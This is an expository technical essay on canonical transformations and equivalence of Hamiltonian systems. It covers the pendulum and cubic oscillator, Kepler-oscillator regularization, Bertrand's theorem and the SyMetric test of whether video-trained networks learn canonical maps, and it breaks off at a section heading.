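In units where mass, length and gravity are all 1, the pendulum has H = p²/2 - cos q, where q is the angle from the downward vertical. Hamilton's equations give q' = p and p' = -sin q. H is constant along every trajectory because the two terms in its time derivative cancel.

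Most changes of variables from (q, p) to (Q, P) destroy this form. To find the ones that keep it, write z for the column (q, p) and A for the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (-1, 0), so that Hamilton's equations become z' = A∇H. If M is the Jacobian matrix of the change, the chain rule turns the velocity into M times the old velocity, and the old gradient into Mᵀ times the new one. The new velocity is therefore MAMᵀ times the new gradient of H. For Hamilton's equations to hold again with the same H, whatever H is, MAMᵀ must equal A. An equivalent form is

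MᵀAM = A.

Goldstein, Poole and Safko (2011), in *Classical Mechanics*, derive this symplectic condition and show that it also covers transformations that change with time. They stress that a canonical transformation must preserve the form of Hamilton's equations for every H, so one devised to solve an oscillator must also do so for a planet orbiting the sun.

With one position and one momentum, MᵀAM equals det M times A, so the condition reduces to det M = 1, which means that the transformation must preserve areas and their orientation in the (q, p) plane. Arnold (1989) explains in *Mathematical Methods of Classical Mechanics* that, with several positions, a canonical transformation preserves the sum of the signed areas of a surface's projections onto the planes (q₁, p₁), (q₂, p₂) and so on. This is a stronger condition than preserving volume. For example, doubling q₁ and halving q₂ preserves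 volume but doubles areas in the (q₁, p₁) plane.

Doubling q and halving p is canonical, and so is the exchange Q = p, P = -q. Because of that exchange, Goldstein and colleagues regard the distinction between positions and momenta as basically one of naming. The map Q = q, P = 2p doubles areas, but Hamilton's equations still hold if we double H as well. Arnold doesn't count this map as canonical and complains that some textbooks do. We will treat it as a separate operation, a rescaling.

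### Action and angle

The harmonic oscillator H = p²/2 + 2q² has angular frequency 2. If we release it from rest at q = 1, its energy is 2 and its orbit is an ellipse with semi-axes 1 and 2, which encloses an area of 2π. The action J is the enclosed area divided by 2π, so J = 1. For a harmonic oscillator, the action always equals the energy divided by the angular frequency.

The angle θ records how far along its orbit the oscillator is:

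q = √J sin θ, p = 2√J cos θ.

The Jacobian determinant of this change is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so θ and J are canonical coordinates, with θ as the position and J as the momentum. In these coordinates H = 2J, and Hamilton's equations become θ' = 2 and J' = 0. Doubling the amplitude raises J from 1 to 4 and the energy from 2 to 8, but the frequency remains 2.

The pendulum's frequency does depend on how far it swings. To define its action and angle, consider two neighbouring orbits with energies H and H + δH. Hamilton's equations move the state along its orbit at a speed equal to the steepness of H, and the strip between the orbits has a width of δH divided by that steepness. In a time δt the state therefore passes a piece of strip with area δH · δt. After a full period T it has passed the whole strip, so

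T = dA/dH,

where A is the area that the orbit encloses. With J = A/2π, the frequency ω = 2π/T is dH/dJ.

The strip argument also shows that elapsed time and energy are canonical coordinates, since a patch that spans δt and δH has area δt · δH. The angle θ is ω times the time since the pendulum last passed the bottom moving right. A small difference in the action J is the corresponding difference in energy divided by ω, so area stays the same and θ and J are canonical too.

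If the pendulum swings out to a largest angle q₀, and κ = sin(q₀/2), then

A = 16[E(κ) - (1 - κ²)K(κ)], T = 4K(κ),

where K and E are the complete elliptic integrals of the first and second kind. *Orbit-averaged spinning and eccentric binary black holes* (2026) gives these formulas for any mass and length. Tiny swings take 2π, or 6.28. A swing out to 90° encloses an area of 6.78, has action 1.08 and takes 7.42. As the turning point approaches the upright position, the period grows without limit and the area approaches 16. One can check the 16 directly. The energy at the edge is 1, so p = ±2 cos(q/2), and the area between these two curves from -π to π is 16.

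The frequency as a function of the action, ω(J), fixes the system up to canonical transformation within the region of swinging orbits. Suppose a second system oscillates about a single stable equilibrium and has the same range of actions and the same frequency at each action. We can then match states with equal θ and J. This match preserves area because both pairs of coordinates are canonical. It carries one motion to the other because J stays constant and θ advances at the same rate in both systems. It is also smooth at the equilibrium, where θ is undefined, because √J cos θ and √J sin θ are smooth functions of the original variables there if we choose suitably where θ starts.

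Conversely, any canonical transformation that carries one motion to the other preserves each orbit's period and the area inside it, and therefore ω(J). The curve is thus a complete invariant for this region. Actions play a similar role in many systems with more positions. *C∞ symplectic invariants of parabolic orbits and flaps in integrable Hamiltonian systems* (2021) describes them as natural invariants of integrable systems, which have as many independent, compatible conserved quantities as positions. Comparing actions between these systems requires allowing for integer combinations of actions and added constants.

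A pendulum that goes over the top lies outside this region. As Arnold notes, the energy level of the upright equilibrium divides the states into three parts, one for swinging and one for each direction of rotation, and each part has its own action and angle. Checking that a network matches ω(J) on swings therefore does not test it on rotations.

### The pendulum and the cubic oscillator

For small angles sin q is close to q - q³/6. A network that had learned only these two terms of the pendulum's force would follow the cubic oscillator

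x'' = -x + x³/6,

with velocity y = x' as its momentum and H = y²/2 + x²/2 - x⁴/24. It oscillates as long as its energy is below 3/2 and x stays between -√6 and √6. Beyond those points the force pushes outwards and x escapes. What follows is a calculation from these formulas, with no experiment behind it.

The solutions of the cubic oscillator are elliptic functions. An orbit with modulus k has amplitude a, where a² = 12k²/(1 + k²), and period 4√(1 + k²)K(k). As k goes from 0 to 1, the period rises steadily from 2π to infinity, just as the pendulum's does. Each swing of the pendulum therefore has the same period as exactly one orbit of the cubic oscillator. For example, a pendulum that swings to 107° and a cubic oscillator with amplitude 1.73 both have period 8.

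We can match each pendulum orbit with the cubic orbit of equal period, and match states on the two orbits that have the same θ. This map is invertible and carries every pendulum motion to a cubic motion with the same timing. The map and its inverse are differentiable, even at the equilibrium, because both frequencies are ω = 1 - J/8 to first order in J. The two regions of oscillation are therefore smoothly conjugate.

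They are not canonically equivalent. At the edge of the cubic oscillator's region y = ±(6 - x²)/√12, and the area between these curves is 8√2, about 11.3. The pendulum's region has area 16, and no canonical transformation can turn one into the other. Shrinking both regions around their equilibria doesn't help, because any conjugacy has to match orbits of equal period, and these enclose different areas:

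| Period | Area inside the pendulum's orbit | Area inside the cubic oscillator's orbit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.75 | 4.43 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 13.18 | 10.35 | 0.78 |
| edge of the region | 16 | 11.31 | 0.71 |

We might want to allow an overall rescaling, since units of momentum are arbitrary and a network may use different ones. But a rescaling multiplies every area by the same factor, and the ratio in the table falls from 1 for tiny swings to 0.71 at the edge. Energy provides a second check, because a rescaling multiplies energy differences by the same factor as areas. The energy difference between the bottom of the well and the edge is 2 for the pendulum and 1.5 for the cubic oscillator, which requires a factor of 0.75, while the areas at the edge require 0.71.

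The truncated law would therefore pass a test of smooth conjugacy with the pendulum on swinging orbits. In the original coordinates, the two laws give different periods at the same amplitude. At 90°, the cubic oscillator's period is 7.59 and the pendulum's is 7.42. The test misses this difference because the smooth coordinate map pairs orbits that have the same period but different amplitudes.

The smooth conjugacy breaks down at the edge, where each system has an unstable equilibrium. Small displacements grow or shrink at rates of 1 and -1 near the pendulum's upright position, and at rates of √2 and -√2 near the cubic oscillator's equilibrium at x = √6. Smooth conjugacy preserves these rates, which are the eigenvalues of the linearized motion, so a test that includes the unstable equilibrium can distinguish the two laws without checking whether area is preserved. Recordings of ordinary swings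 would not include this equilibrium. *Semi-global symplectic invariants of the spherical pendulum* (2011) credits Bolsinov with the invariants for smooth conjugacy, and Dufour, Molino and Toulet with the separate invariants for smooth canonical transformations in systems with one position coordinate.

### A correct motion with the wrong area

A network can also fail the canonical test even though its motion is exactly right. If a network ran the cubic oscillator, the coordinate map just constructed would translate its states into those of a pendulum, with every swing on time for as long as it ran, but the map doesn't preserve area.

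It does carry the pendulum's areas along with it. A symplectic form is a rule that assigns a signed area to each small patch of states, and for one position and one momentum the standard rule is ordinary area. Suppose we give each patch of the (x, y) plane the area of the corresponding patch of pendulum states. Relative to ordinary area, this new form has a density ρ that is constant along each orbit. It is 1 at the equilibrium, averages about 1.6 between the orbits of period 8 and 10, and grows without limit towards the edge, which brings the total to 16. With G for the pendulum's energy carried over to the (x, y) plane, the equations

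x' = (1/ρ) ∂G/∂y, y' = -(1/ρ) ∂G/∂x

produce exactly the motion of the cubic oscillator. One and the same motion is therefore Hamiltonian in two ways, with two different forms and two different energies.

The Euler top is a rigid body that spins freely about its centre of mass. *Semi-global symplectic invariants of the Euler top* (2012) compares it with the pendulum near their unstable equilibria, using an invariant whose leading coefficient is ln 32 for the pendulum and at most ln 4 for any Euler top. No Euler top is therefore canonically equivalent to a pendulum there. This is consistent with an older theorem that rigid-body motion reduces to pendulum motion because, as the paper notes, the theorem uses a different Poisson structure. A Poisson structure is another way of specifying the symplectic form. Only one of the available structures comes from the original physical system, and canonical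 equivalence requires keeping it.

The hidden activations of an ordinary recurrent network are not paired into positions and momenta, so the network has no symplectic form of its own. We have to supply one before we can test whether a coordinate map h is canonical. That form has to be chosen independently of h, because carrying the pendulum's form back through a fitted h would make h canonical by definition, and the test could not fail. Some networks that learn mechanics from video have designated latent positions and momenta, so we can measure how nearly a coordinate map is symplectic.

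Another way is to vary the law by giving the network the strength of gravity g as an input. Suppose a single h translates the network's motion correctly for every g. At any fixed g, the pendulum preserves ordinary area, but it also preserves many other forms, because any density ρ that is constant along its orbits gives one. Orbits for different values of g cross each other, so a density that is constant along all of them must be constant everywhere. Ordinary area is therefore the only form preserved at every g, up to a constant factor. Transferring it to the network gives a form that the network's own rules determine up to that factor, and h is canonical up to rescaling. This argument doesn't work for a network trained on only one pendulum.

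Some rules preserve no symplectic form. If the network's swings die away, every small disc of states around the equilibrium shrinks towards a point, and its area under any smooth form shrinks to zero. It is therefore useful to check for a loss of area near the equilibrium, even before finding h. Butterfield (2005) states the general principle that a vector field generates canonical transformations exactly when it is Hamiltonian.

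### When every system passes

Without further conditions, canonical equivalence is too weak to distinguish one system from another. The first reason is that all Hamiltonian motions look alike locally, away from equilibria. We have seen that elapsed time and energy are canonical coordinates. If Q is the time since the pendulum crossed a chosen curve and P is its energy, then Q' = 1 and P' = 0. Any other system that isn't at rest has the same equations in these coordinates. Arnold uses this construction to prove that every symplectic form looks the same locally. Almost any function can serve as the first momentum, and the matching position is the time along the flow it generates. With more positions, we can choose all the remaining coordinates to be constant.

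A falling stone has H = p²/2 + q in suitable units. Setting Q = -p and P = H again gives Q' = 1 and P' = 0, with a Jacobian determinant of 1. The stone and the moving pendulum are therefore canonically equivalent on a patch of states, which need not be small. If we cut the pendulum's region along the states at the bottom that are moving right, time and energy serve as coordinates everywhere except on the cut and at the equilibrium. The difference appears only when the pendulum comes back to the cut, because the stone never returns to an earlier state. A test on pieces of swings shorter than a period could therefore mistake a falling stone for a pendulum.

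If h may send many states to one, even matching complete swings doesn't show that the network has learned the pendulum's law. Suppose a network's state consists of a clock reading Q and a stored number P. Let h send (Q, P) to the state that a pendulum with energy P reaches at time Q after passing the bottom. This h is a semiconjugacy onto the swinging pendulum (leaving out the equilibrium), and it preserves area near every state. But the pendulum's law is in h, since the network only counts time and stores a number.

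The second reason for emptiness is time. Goldstein and colleagues show that a canonical transformation that changes with time replaces H by K = H + ∂F/∂t, where F(q, P, t) is a generating function, from which one can derive the transformation. Its derivative with respect to q gives the old momentum p. Hamilton-Jacobi theory looks for an F that makes K zero:

H(q, ∂F/∂q, t) + ∂F/∂t = 0.

If K is zero, the new positions and momenta never change. This is a powerful way to solve equations of motion, but it ruins canonical equivalence as a test. The simplest such transformation labels each state with the state it came from at time 0. For the oscillator H = (p² + q²)/2, this gives

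Q = q cos t - p sin t, P = q sin t + p cos t,

and differentiating confirms that both are constant. In this sense any two systems with the same number of positions are equivalent, as long as their motions don't run off to infinity in finite time. Both are equivalent to a system in which nothing moves. A decoder that receives the elapsed time as an input could likewise produce perfect swings from a network whose state never changes.

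Three restrictions make the test informative again. The map h must not depend on time, which excludes the Hamilton-Jacobi construction. It must also be valid and invertible on the whole region, including the equilibrium and complete periods, which excludes the stone and the clock. The first two restrictions are enough for an exact comparison, and under them ω(J) determines whether such a map exists.

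The third restriction limits how complicated h may be. We need it because nobody can check invertibility on every state of a real network. The clock's h has to contain the solution of the pendulum equation for every energy, repeated for as many swings as the clock may count. By contrast, if the network runs the pendulum's law in rotated or stretched coordinates, h can be linear. There is no standard measure of complexity for this purpose, so the investigator should fix the allowed class of maps before fitting one and report how the result changes when that class grows.

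### What canonical equivalence leaves out

Even a canonical match on the whole region doesn't determine the force. For example, a particle of mass 1 can move along the position x = q + (1 - cos q)/2 with potential energy -cos q. At energy 0 the pendulum swings between -1.57 and 1.57, while the particle moves between -1.07 and 2.07. At each energy, the distance between the turning points is the same for both systems, and these distances determine the area enclosed by each orbit. The pendulum and the particle therefore have the same curve ω(J), which makes them canonically equivalent. But at energy 0 the force on the particle has magnitude 0.67 at the right turning point and 2 at the left one, whereas the force on the pendulum has magnitude 1 at both.

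The force as a function of position may be part of a physical theory's description of the world, or only part of one way of writing the theory down. Philosophers of physics have argued over a closely related question: whether Hamiltonian mechanics, which uses positions and momenta, has the same content as Lagrangian mechanics, which uses positions and velocities. Textbooks normally treat the two as interchangeable.

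North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian descriptions are not genuinely equivalent, because their state spaces have different structure. The Hamiltonian state space has a symplectic form, while she takes the Lagrangian one to have a metric, which also fixes lengths and angles. She concludes that the Hamiltonian description has less structure and is therefore more accurate. If she is right, a canonical match preserves what is fundamental, and the lopsided force is unlikely to be an additional fact.

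In *On North's "The Structure of Physics"*, Swanson and Halvorson (2012) point out difficulties for North's argument and for attempts to minimise structure in general. One problem is that a particular system needs a Hamiltonian as well as a symplectic form. If we keep track of which variables are positions, the kinetic energy in the Hamiltonian also contains a metric, so the comparison depends on what we count as structure.

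Curiel (2011) takes the opposite side from North in a draft of *Classical mechanics is Lagrangian; It is not Hamiltonian* (2014). He agrees that the two frameworks differ, but argues from general properties of classical systems that such systems have exactly the structure Lagrangian mechanics provides and none peculiar to Hamiltonian mechanics. On this view, a canonical transformation that mixes positions with momenta can discard something physical.

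Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, asks for more precision about what is being compared. He applies a standard of equivalence from Halvorson and Weatherall that considers both a theory's models and the maps between them. *Hamiltonian Privilege* summarises his answer as depending on the version of Hamiltonian mechanics. The two formulations are equivalent if the Hamiltonian state space is a cotangent bundle, which specifies which variables are positions, and if velocities and momenta determine each other. They are not equivalent if the state space is a general symplectic manifold, which has a symplectic form but does not specify which variables are positions. Bradley (2025) argues that the equivalence extends in a precise sense to gauge theories, where velocities and momenta do not determine each other.

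Barrett's distinction seems the most useful for testing networks, because it corresponds to a choice of coordinate maps. To keep the record of positions, we allow only point transformations, in which the new position depends on the old position alone. Goldstein and colleagues show that all point transformations are canonical, but they make up only a small subset of the canonical transformations. With Q = f(q) and the matching momentum P = p/f'(q), the kinetic energy p²/2 becomes f'(q)²P²/2. For this to equal P²/2, the slope of f has to be 1 or -1, so f can only shift or reflect the position. Neither a shift nor a reflection turns the pendulum's force into the lopsided one, so the two systems are not equivalent under point transformations. A canonical match is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the pendulum's force law, and h must also recover the measured angle from whatever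 the network uses as its position.

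## Planetary motion rewritten as an oscillator

The sun's pull on a planet weakens with the square of the distance, while a spring's pull on a weight grows in proportion to how far the spring is stretched. Changing both the coordinates and the time variable turns the planet's motion into the weight's. Whether the two count as the same system depends on how much of the timing we want to keep.

### Squaring the plane

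Choose units in which the gravitational constant times the sun's mass is 1. Put the sun at the origin and write the planet's position in its orbital plane as a complex number z = x + iy. Newton's law is then

d²z/dt² = -z/|z|³.

The Levi-Civita transformation replaces z by a complex number w with z = w², and the time t by a new time s with dt = |z| ds. Near the sun, where |z| is small, a short stretch of t corresponds to a long stretch of s. A prime means the derivative with respect to s, and w̄ is the complex conjugate of w.

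The planet's velocity is v = 2ww'/|w|² = 2w'/w̄. Putting this into the energy E = |v|²/2 - 1/|z| gives

2|w'|² - E|w|² = 1.

Differentiating v once more and inserting Newton's law gives w̄w'' = |w'|² - 1/2. By the energy equation the right side is E|w|²/2, so

w'' = (E/2) w.

For a bound orbit, E is negative and the equation describes a harmonic oscillator in the plane. Horvathy (2014), in *The laws of planetary motion, derived from those of a harmonic oscillator*, works through the same derivation and extends it to unbound orbits. At zero energy, w moves along a straight line, and squaring the points on that line gives a parabola. At positive energy, the force on w points away from the origin.

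For example, an orbit with semi-major axis a = 1 (half the ellipse's longest diameter) and eccentricity e = 0.6 has a distance from the sun that varies between 0.4 and 1.6. Its energy is -1/(2a) = -0.5, so the oscillator's equation is w'' = -w/4. If s and t are both zero at perihelion, the point closest to the sun, the solution is w = 0.632 cos(s/2) + 1.265i sin(s/2), and real time is t = s - 0.6 sin s.

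| s | w | z | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.4 | 0 |
| π/2 | 0.447 + 0.894i | -0.6 + 0.8i | 0.97 |
| π | 1.265i | -1.6 | 3.14 |
| 3π/2 | -0.447 + 0.894i | -0.6 - 0.8i | 5.31 |
| 2π | -0.632 | 0.4 | 6.28 |

The point w moves on an ellipse centred on the origin, and its square moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The first two rows are 0.97 apart in real time and the next two are 2.17 apart, because the planet moves fastest near the sun. After one planetary year, w has gone halfway round its ellipse and has the opposite sign, so it takes two years to return to its starting value.

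Levi-Civita wanted to deal with collisions. When a planet falls straight into the sun, its speed grows without limit and Newton's equation breaks down. In the new variables, w passes through 0 with |w'| = 0.707 and continues on the other side, so z = w² goes back out along the same line.

### Which grade of sameness this is

*Operator formulation of Classical mechanics* (2024) calls the planar Kepler problem (motion under inverse-square attraction) and the planar oscillator equivalent because this coordinate map and change of time turn one equation into the other. This equivalence is weaker than conjugacy in three ways.

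First, the speed along each trajectory changes by a factor that varies along the orbit. Second, the coordinate map is two-to-one, because w and -w give the same z and the same velocity. If we treat w and -w as a single state and leave out w = 0, we get an orbital equivalence.

Third, the match holds at only one energy at a time, because each E gives a different oscillator. Even then, only the oscillator states with 2|w'|² - E|w|² = 1 correspond to the planet's motion. *Kustaanheimo-Stiefel Regularization and the Quadrupolar Conjugacy* (Zhao, 2013) shows that squaring w in the other states still produces a Kepler ellipse, but around a sun of a different mass. If the left side equals 1.1, for example, the sun is 10% heavier. If a network ran this oscillator and its state drifted so that the left side no longer equalled 1, its predictions would therefore still look like planetary orbits.

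The coordinate map is canonical, apart from being two-to-one. Zhao shows that it preserves the symplectic form if we give w the momentum 2w̄v, which equals 4w'. But it doesn't turn the planet's Hamiltonian into the oscillator's. For that, we have to subtract the constant E from the planet's Hamiltonian and multiply the result by |z|, and the multiplication changes the time variable. A test that checks only whether h is symplectic would therefore pass the Levi-Civita map, even though the map doesn't preserve the timing.

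In three dimensions, the corresponding construction, due to Kustaanheimo and Stiefel, needs an oscillator with four coordinates. Each state of the planet then corresponds to a circle of oscillator states.

### The lost periods

Newton's law has a scaling symmetry: multiplying all distances by ρ² and all times by ρ³, and dividing all velocities by ρ, turns one solution into another. An orbit four times as large (ρ = 2) therefore takes eight times as long. This is Kepler's third law, and in our units the period is 2πa^(3/2). *On the Regularization of the Kepler Problem* (Heckman and de Laat, 2010) uses this symmetry to reduce all negative energies to a single value.

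| Semi-major axis | Energy | One circuit of the planet in s | One circuit in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -1 | 4.44 | 2.22 |
| 1 | -0.5 | 6.28 | 6.28 |
| 2 | -0.25 | 8.89 | 17.8 |

An oscillator with a fixed spring has the same period at every amplitude. Topological conjugacy preserves periods, so no such oscillator is conjugate to planetary motion over a range of energies. The periods differ even when measured in the time s, because the Levi-Civita transformation gives larger orbits a weaker spring. We could rescale s separately for each energy to make the periods equal, but then the equation for w would contain no information about how period depends on orbit size.

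The grade determines how much of Kepler's third law a change of coordinates preserves. A conjugacy can pair orbits of different sizes, as with the pendulum and the cubic oscillator, so it need not preserve the power 3/2. That power relates time to distance, and checking it requires either a coordinate map that recovers the planet's measured position or a canonical map, as the second way of rewriting the orbit shows.

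### Orbital elements

Astronomers usually describe an orbit by its elements. In a plane, four are enough: the semi-major axis a, the eccentricity e, the direction g of perihelion, and the mean anomaly M, a phase that is 0 at perihelion and increases at a constant rate of 2π per orbit.

All four follow from the position and velocity at one moment. In the second row of the first table, the planet is at (-0.6, 0.8) with velocity (-1, 0). Its energy is 1/2 - 1 = -0.5, which gives a = 1. Its angular momentum xv_y - yv_x is 0.8, and since this equals √(a(1 - e²)), e is 0.6. The Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector, another conserved quantity, is (0.6, 0). Its length is the eccentricity and it points towards perihelion, so g = 0.

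To find the phase we need the eccentric anomaly u, an angle that locates the planet on its ellipse and equals s/√a. Kepler's equation,

M = u - e sin u,

then gives M = 0.97. In these coordinates, a, e and g stay constant and M grows at the rate a^(-3/2). The time is still t, and each state has one set of elements, from which we can recover position and velocity. So this change of coordinates is a smooth conjugacy on the region where the elements are defined.

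It becomes canonical if we replace a and e by two momenta, L = √a and G = L√(1 - e²). Charles Delaunay introduced these variables around 1860 for his theory of the Moon's motion. The derivation in Laskar (2014), *Andoyer construction for Hill and Delaunay variables*, starts from the requirement that the energy -1/(2a), differentiated with respect to L, must give the rate a^(-3/2) at which M grows. Up to a constant, only L = √a does this. He then pairs G, which is the angular momentum, with the angle g, and verifies directly that the full change of variables preserves the symplectic form. The Hamiltonian becomes

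H = -1/(2L²),

so M advances at the rate 1/L³. In the terms used for the pendulum, L is an action and M its angle, so a canonical coordinate map preserves the relation between period and action, T = 2πL³. If the network uses other units, L changes by a constant factor and the power 3 remains. But a system whose phase advanced at the rate 1/L² would still be smoothly conjugate to planetary motion, since we could match each planetary L with the value L^(3/2) in that system.

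The elements break down at the boundaries of the region where they apply. A circular orbit has no perihelion, so g and M are undefined, although their sum still locates the planet. At the other extreme, an orbit with no angular momentum is a straight line that ends in a collision.

The trouble with circular orbits comes only from the choice of coordinates, and a map that Ligon and Schaaf found in 1976 avoids it. Their map improves on one by Jürgen Moser, which takes the velocities of a planet at a fixed energy to points on a sphere. As the planet orbits, the point moves along a great circle at a speed that is constant in the time s. Hsu (2026), in *Anomaly Reparametrization of the Ligon–Schaaf Regularization in the Kepler problem*, shows that Ligon and Schaaf's extra step rotates each state along its great circle by u - M, the difference between the two anomalies. The point then moves at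 constant speed in real time. Heckman and de Laat prove that the map is canonical on all negative energies at once and that it keeps the time t. The rate of rotation on the sphere depends on the momentum in the same way as M's rate depends on L.

### Which forces close every orbit

The Hamiltonian -1/(2L²) does not contain G, so the perihelion stays fixed and the planet retraces the same ellipse. For most other forces, the energy also depends on G, so the perihelion moves and the orbit is a rosette that never closes. A central force points towards a fixed centre and depends only on the distance from it. In 1873 Joseph Bertrand proved that the only attractive central forces that close every bounded orbit are the inverse-square force and the linear force of a spring.

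*Isochrony in 3D radial potentials* (2018) states the theorem only for non-circular orbits that stay between a nonzero minimum and a maximum distance from the centre. If an attraction falls off faster than the inverse cube, no such orbits exist, since every bounded orbit is either a circle or hits the centre.

The proof uses the angle through which the planet turns as it moves from its nearest point to its farthest. An orbit closes exactly when this angle is a rational multiple of 180°. If every orbit closes, the angle must be the same for all of them, because it varies continuously from orbit to orbit and would otherwise pass through irrational multiples.

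*A truly elementary proof of Bertrand's theorem* (Chin, 2014) computes the angle in two limits. For nearly circular orbits, a constant angle requires a potential energy proportional to a power r^α of the distance (or to the logarithm of the distance, the case α = 0), and the angle is 180°/√(2 + α). For very elongated orbits, the angle is 90° if α is positive and 180°/(2 + α) if α lies between -2 and 0. The two results agree only for α = 2, the spring, and α = -1, gravity. The first limit alone rules out the logarithm, because 180°/√2 is irrational.

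Under an attraction proportional to 1/r^2.75, for example, the angle is 360° for nearly circular orbits and 720° for the most elongated ones. Both are whole numbers of turns, but the orbits in between have intermediate angles, and most of them don't close. A test on nearly circular orbits alone would find almost perfect closure even though the law is wrong.

Closure is a useful invariant because even orbital equivalence preserves it. An invertible continuous map can't turn a rosette that fills a surface of states into a closed loop. We can therefore look for closure in a network's hidden state without knowing the coordinate map or how much real time one step represents. If the network follows some central force and orbits of every shape and size close, the force must be either inverse-square or proportional to distance.

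Bertrand's contemporary Pafnuty Chebyshev had a similar use in mind. In his paper, translated by Santos, Soares and Tort (2007) in *An English translation of Bertrand's theorem*, Bertrand reports Chebyshev's remark that the theorem was of no use for the planets, whose theory was already so perfect, but could help extend Newton's law to double stars.

The test needs long runs to detect small departures from the inverse-square law. If the force falls as 1/r^2.1 instead of 1/r², the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by 19.5° per circuit, which is easy to see. With 1/r^2.001 it advances by only 0.18°, and an error of about a degree in the network's predictions would mask the difference for many circuits. The assumption of a central force also matters, because many other systems have only closed orbits.

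Bound orbits close under both gravity and the spring force, so closure can't distinguish the two. For orbits that go round the centre in one direction and never pass through it, there is even an invertible orbital equivalence between the two systems, covering all energies. Their periods do distinguish them, because all the spring's orbits have the same period, whereas orbits under gravity have a continuous range of periods.

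### A network that stores an oscillation

Suppose the hidden state of a network trained on orbits goes round an ellipse like that of w, and squaring it gives the planet's path. If the state advances uniformly with real time, the decoded planet follows the right path with the wrong timing. On the orbit in the first table, it would be at -0.04 + 0.66i at t = 0.97, when the real planet is at -0.6 + 0.8i. Both would return to perihelion at t = 6.28. If the claim is only that the network has learned the shapes of orbits, this error doesn't count against it.

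A better decoder can correct the timing by reading the phase of the uniform oscillation as M and solving Kepler's equation for u before squaring. At a single energy this works for every eccentricity below 1, so a linear oscillator maps onto planetary motion in real time, with two oscillator states for each planetary state. We therefore can't tell from orbits of one energy whether the network contains more than an oscillator, even if every prediction is correct. If it contains only an oscillator, then part of the law, Kepler's equation, is in the decoder, as part of the pendulum's law was when h turned a clock into a pendulum.

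If the hidden oscillation has a fixed period P, any decoder that depends only on the current state must produce motions that repeat after P. It therefore cannot reproduce orbits of different sizes whose periods range continuously from 2.22 to 17.8. Reproducing them requires the network's oscillation rate to change with energy. To match gravity, the rate must fall by a factor of eight when the decoded orbit becomes four times as large.

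## Networks that learn mechanics from video: testing for a canonical map

A network can predict planetary orbits correctly while its decoder implements part of the law, so good predictions don't show whether its internal state follows the full law. *SyMetric* (Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021) tested the internal state directly by checking whether a canonical transformation relates it to the true positions and momenta of the system in a video.

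Higgins and colleagues worked with the Hamiltonian Generative Network (HGN). Its encoder turns a few video frames into a latent state, a list of numbers that the designers divide into positions and momenta. A second network assigns an energy to every latent state, and Hamilton's equations with this learned energy move the state forward. A decoder draws each frame from the latent positions. The latent space therefore has a symplectic form before anyone fits a coordinate map, unlike the latent space of an ordinary recurrent network. They also built an improved version, HGN++, with 32 latent numbers instead of 512.

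### How the test works

The coordinate map is a function F from latent states S to true states s. Write K for the learned energy, H for the true one, J for the Jacobian of F (in this section J is not the action), and A for the matrix in Hamilton's equations, in whatever size the space requires. The latent state has velocity A∇K. Suppose that the learned energy is the true energy in other units, K(S) = cH(F(S)). The chain-rule argument behind the symplectic condition then gives the translated state F(S) the velocity

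c(JAJᵀ)∇H.

The true velocity is A∇H, so the motions agree for every H if cJAJᵀ = A.

In practice the test has four steps:

1. Fit F to pairs of latent and true states. One version uses polynomials and raises the degree from 1 to at most 5 until F explains over 90% of the variance in the true states. The other uses a small neural network.
2. Compute R², the share of that variance which F explains.
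3. Compute B = JAJᵀ at many points, and from it the symplecticity error Sym, the mean squared difference between the entries of cBBᵀ and those of the identity matrix.
4. Pass the model if R² is above 0.9 and Sym is below 0.05.

Higgins and colleagues use the product BBᵀ because the learned energy may be a negative multiple of the true one. B is then a multiple of -A, and multiplying B by its transpose removes the sign.

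In the derivation, the latent trajectory follows the dynamics given by the learned energy, so a high R² already means that F approximately maps the network's own motion to the true motion. This makes F an approximate semiconjugacy on the sampled trajectories. Sym also tests whether F is canonical. An R² of 0.9 is a loose standard for the semiconjugacy, since it allows a typical error of 32% of the spread of the true states.

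### Two passes in thirteen datasets

Eight of the thirteen datasets show a mass on a spring, a pendulum, a double pendulum or two bodies under gravity, each in a version with fixed physical constants and a version with varying ones. Two show repeated games in which the players' strategies cycle, two show colliding particles, and one shows the view from a camera circling a room. Higgins and colleagues trained 119 models on sequences of 60 frames. They used valid prediction time as an independent check, which is the number of steps before a predicted frame differs from the true one by more than a fixed threshold. They measured it on sequences of 256 to 1,000 steps and averaged the results for predicting forwards and backwards in time.

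Only models trained on the two mass-spring datasets passed. The table gives results for HGN++ on some of the thirteen datasets, with the neural-network version of F first and the polynomial version second.

| Dataset | Valid prediction time | R² | Sym | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-spring | 937 | 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | yes |
| Mass-spring, varying constants | 568 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.03 / 0.04 | yes |
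| Matching pennies (game) | 641 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.35 / 0.25 | no |
| Two-body | 447 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.15 | no |
| Pendulum | 85 | 0.54 / 0.96 | 1.76 / 0.61 | no |
| Double pendulum | 5.5 | 0.40 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.24 | no |
| 16 particles | 0 | 0.0 / 0.64 | 0.02 / 0.02 | no |

The two-body model predicted accurately for about 447 steps, more than seven times the length of its training sequences, but failed the test for a canonical map. To decide which measure was right, Higgins and colleagues applied F to the latent trajectories and plotted the results. The two-body and matching-pennies trajectories differed qualitatively from the true motion. The mass-spring model with varying constants followed the true motion but slipped out of phase after about 300 steps, because the encoder's estimate of the starting state was slightly wrong. Seven of this model's latent variables carried information.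 One position and its momentum represented the oscillation, and the other five stayed constant, with two storing colour and one storing the mass.

Higgins and colleagues also calculated each measure's rank correlation with valid prediction time, using only the 20% of models with the longest valid prediction times. It was 0.07 for the ordinary pixel error on sequences of training length and 0.33 for the pixel error on the next 60 steps. For R² it was 0.59 with the neural-network F and 0.41 with the polynomial, and for Sym it was 0.37 and 0.45. This group contains only about 24 of the 119 models, so chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.2. The comparison shows that the ordinary pixel error is nearly useless for choosing among good models, but it doesn't show that Sym is better than measuring pixel error over a longer prediction.

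### What Sym measures for one position and one momentum

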